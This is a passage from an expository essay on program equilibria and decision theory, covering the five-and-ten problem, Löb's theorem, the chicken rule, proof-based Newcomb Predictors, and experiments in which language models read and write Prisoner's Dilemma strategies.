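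Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers. The list fixes the number of levels of simulation in advance, and each simulated program gets a shortened list, which puts it at a lower level. At the lowest level, the programs act without simulating anyone. These programs can reach any achievable payoffs that give every player more than the others could force them down to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

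### Five dollars or ten

The reasoning that helps two FairBots can mislead a program that is on its own. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and gets whatever it takes. It knows its own code and the rules, and it chooses by looking for proofs about what each act would bring:

```
AGENT:
    if there is a proof that
       (I take $5 → I get $5) and (I take $10 → I get $0):
        take $5
    otherwise: take $10
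```

Let φ be the sentence that the agent is trying to prove. PA can prove that if φ is provable, then φ is true. Suppose φ is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes $5. The first half of φ is true because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true because the agent doesn't take $10, and in logic "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Since PA can prove this implication from provability to truth, Löb's theorem implies that φ is provable, so the agent takes $5.

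Everything PA has proved here is true, but the agent wrongly treats "I take $10 → I get $0" as a claim about what would happen if it took $10. The conditional is true only because the agent doesn't take $10, and the agent doesn't take $10 only because it has proved the conditional.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that this agent isn't trying to maximise anything, because its programmer told it to look for one arbitrary sentence. The objection is fair to this version, but a more sensible agent might look for any proof that one act pays more than the other and act on the first it finds. Its choice then depends on the order of the search. If it looks first for a proof that $10 is better, the same reasoning leads it to take $10. An agent that chooses correctly only because of its search order hasn't solved the problem.

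One repair is the "chicken rule", which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* mentions alongside a version that uses chance. If the agent ever proves that it won't perform some act, it performs that act immediately. This makes it contrary, like Scriven's agent, but only toward its own proofs. PA proves that taking $10 pays $10, so if it also proved that taking $10 pays nothing, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, it can't prove that taking $10 pays nothing, and the agent takes the $10.

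In the version that uses chance, the agent tries every act with a small probability, so it has some evidence about acts it would normally avoid. It therefore sometimes takes the $5. These experiments can also mislead the agent if the Predictor doesn't foresee them, as happened with Bell and colleagues' learners.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent should instead reason about copies of itself, each altered to choose a particular act at this decision. The copy that takes $10 gets $10, so the agent takes the $10 too. But like CDT, this agent alters only the act, so it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

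### A Predictor that needs a proof

These results carry over to a Predictor that fills the opaque box only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. An agent whose code just returns "one-box" gets the $1 million. No proof of one-boxing exists for an agent that always two-boxes, so it gets $1,000, like the strong agent that simulates its Predictor.

Now take an agent that one-boxes if it expects the box to be full and two-boxes if it expects it to be empty. This response rule had two fixed points when the agent could see the boxes. If the agent has to rely on proofs instead, the outcome depends on what each side needs to prove. Filling the box and one-boxing take the place of cooperating, and the four pairings of FairBot and CupodBot give all four outcomes of Newcomb's problem:

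| | Agent one-boxes only if it proves that the box is full | Agent two-boxes only if it proves that the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor fills the box only if it proves one-boxing** | Full box, one-boxing: $1,000,000 | Empty box, one-boxing: $0 |
| **Predictor leaves it empty only if it proves two-boxing** | Full box, two-boxing: $1,001,000 | Empty box, two-boxing: $1,000 |

In the top-left and bottom-right cases, the prediction is correct by Löb's theorem. In the other two, neither program finds the proof it seeks, so both take their default actions and the prediction is wrong. Two Predictors with equally powerful proof searches can therefore treat the same agent very differently, depending on what they do when they find no proof.

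The five-and-ten problem can arise here too. Suppose the Predictor runs the agent's program, and the agent first looks for a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. If such a proof exists, the agent two-boxes, the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and both claims are true. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so the agent gets $1,000. A program that simply returned "one-box" would have got $1 million.

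The chicken rule prevents this mistake but can make the agent harder to predict. A proof that the agent one-boxes is also a proof that it doesn't two-box, so it would trigger the rule and make the agent two-box. If PA is reliable, it therefore contains no proof that the agent one-boxes. A Predictor that searches only for proofs in PA will leave the box empty, even if the agent one-boxes. The Predictor needs stronger axioms than the agent's to predict such an agent.

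### How much does the other program have to see?

So far each program has been able to read all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only partial information about each other. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if the player can always make their program act differently without changing what the opponent observes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has exactly the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

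In Newcomb's problem, if the prediction is hidden and the Predictor scores a point for being right, the only stable outcome is that the agent takes both boxes and the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Some readers of the problem planned to switch to both boxes at the last moment, hoping the Predictor would not detect the change. If everyone could switch undetected, a sensible Predictor would never fill the box.

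Language models can already predict some of the behaviour of short programs by reading their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88.0% of the strategies when their names were hidden, and for 84.2% when random strings replaced all the names in the code. This is much easier than predicting a FairBot, because an unconditional cooperator doesn't predict anything, so there is no circularity to resolve.

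In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages, and before every stage after the first, the agents could read the program their opponent had used in the previous one. The programs could also read the opponent's current code while playing, but did so much less after the first stage. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved toward simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves rather than its code. Yet only 9.9% of the strategies after the first stage showed no reaction to the opponent's earlier program. The agents were now doing most of the reading, instead of their programs. An agent that reads the last stage's code before writing its reply avoids the circularity, because the program it reads can no longer change. Newcomb's Predictor and players who meet only once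 don't have this advantage.

### Writing a program and being one

Programmers choose their code before the programs read each other, so the choice causally affects what the opposing program does. If your opponent has submitted FairBot, CDT recommends submitting a program that provably cooperates and gets 10, rather than one that defects and gets 1. CDT likewise recommends committing to one-box before Newcomb's Predictor makes its forecast.

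However, no program is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects. FairBot gets 1 against TrollBot, while a program that cooperates with everyone gets 10. The best program to submit therefore depends on which opponents are likely. Barasz and colleagues think that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot.

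An agent facing the boxes differs from a programmer because its code is already running. The theorems establish what that code will do, but they don't evaluate it. FairBot's code doesn't mention payoffs, so it would still cooperate with another FairBot if a lone defector got a million. An FDT agent compares the payoffs of its possible outputs. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They answer "no, not yet", because the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code and the computations could be enormous. A follower of CDT would object even if neither were a problem, because once FairBot has proved that its opponent will cooperate, it could defect and get 11, but it cooperates and gets 10.
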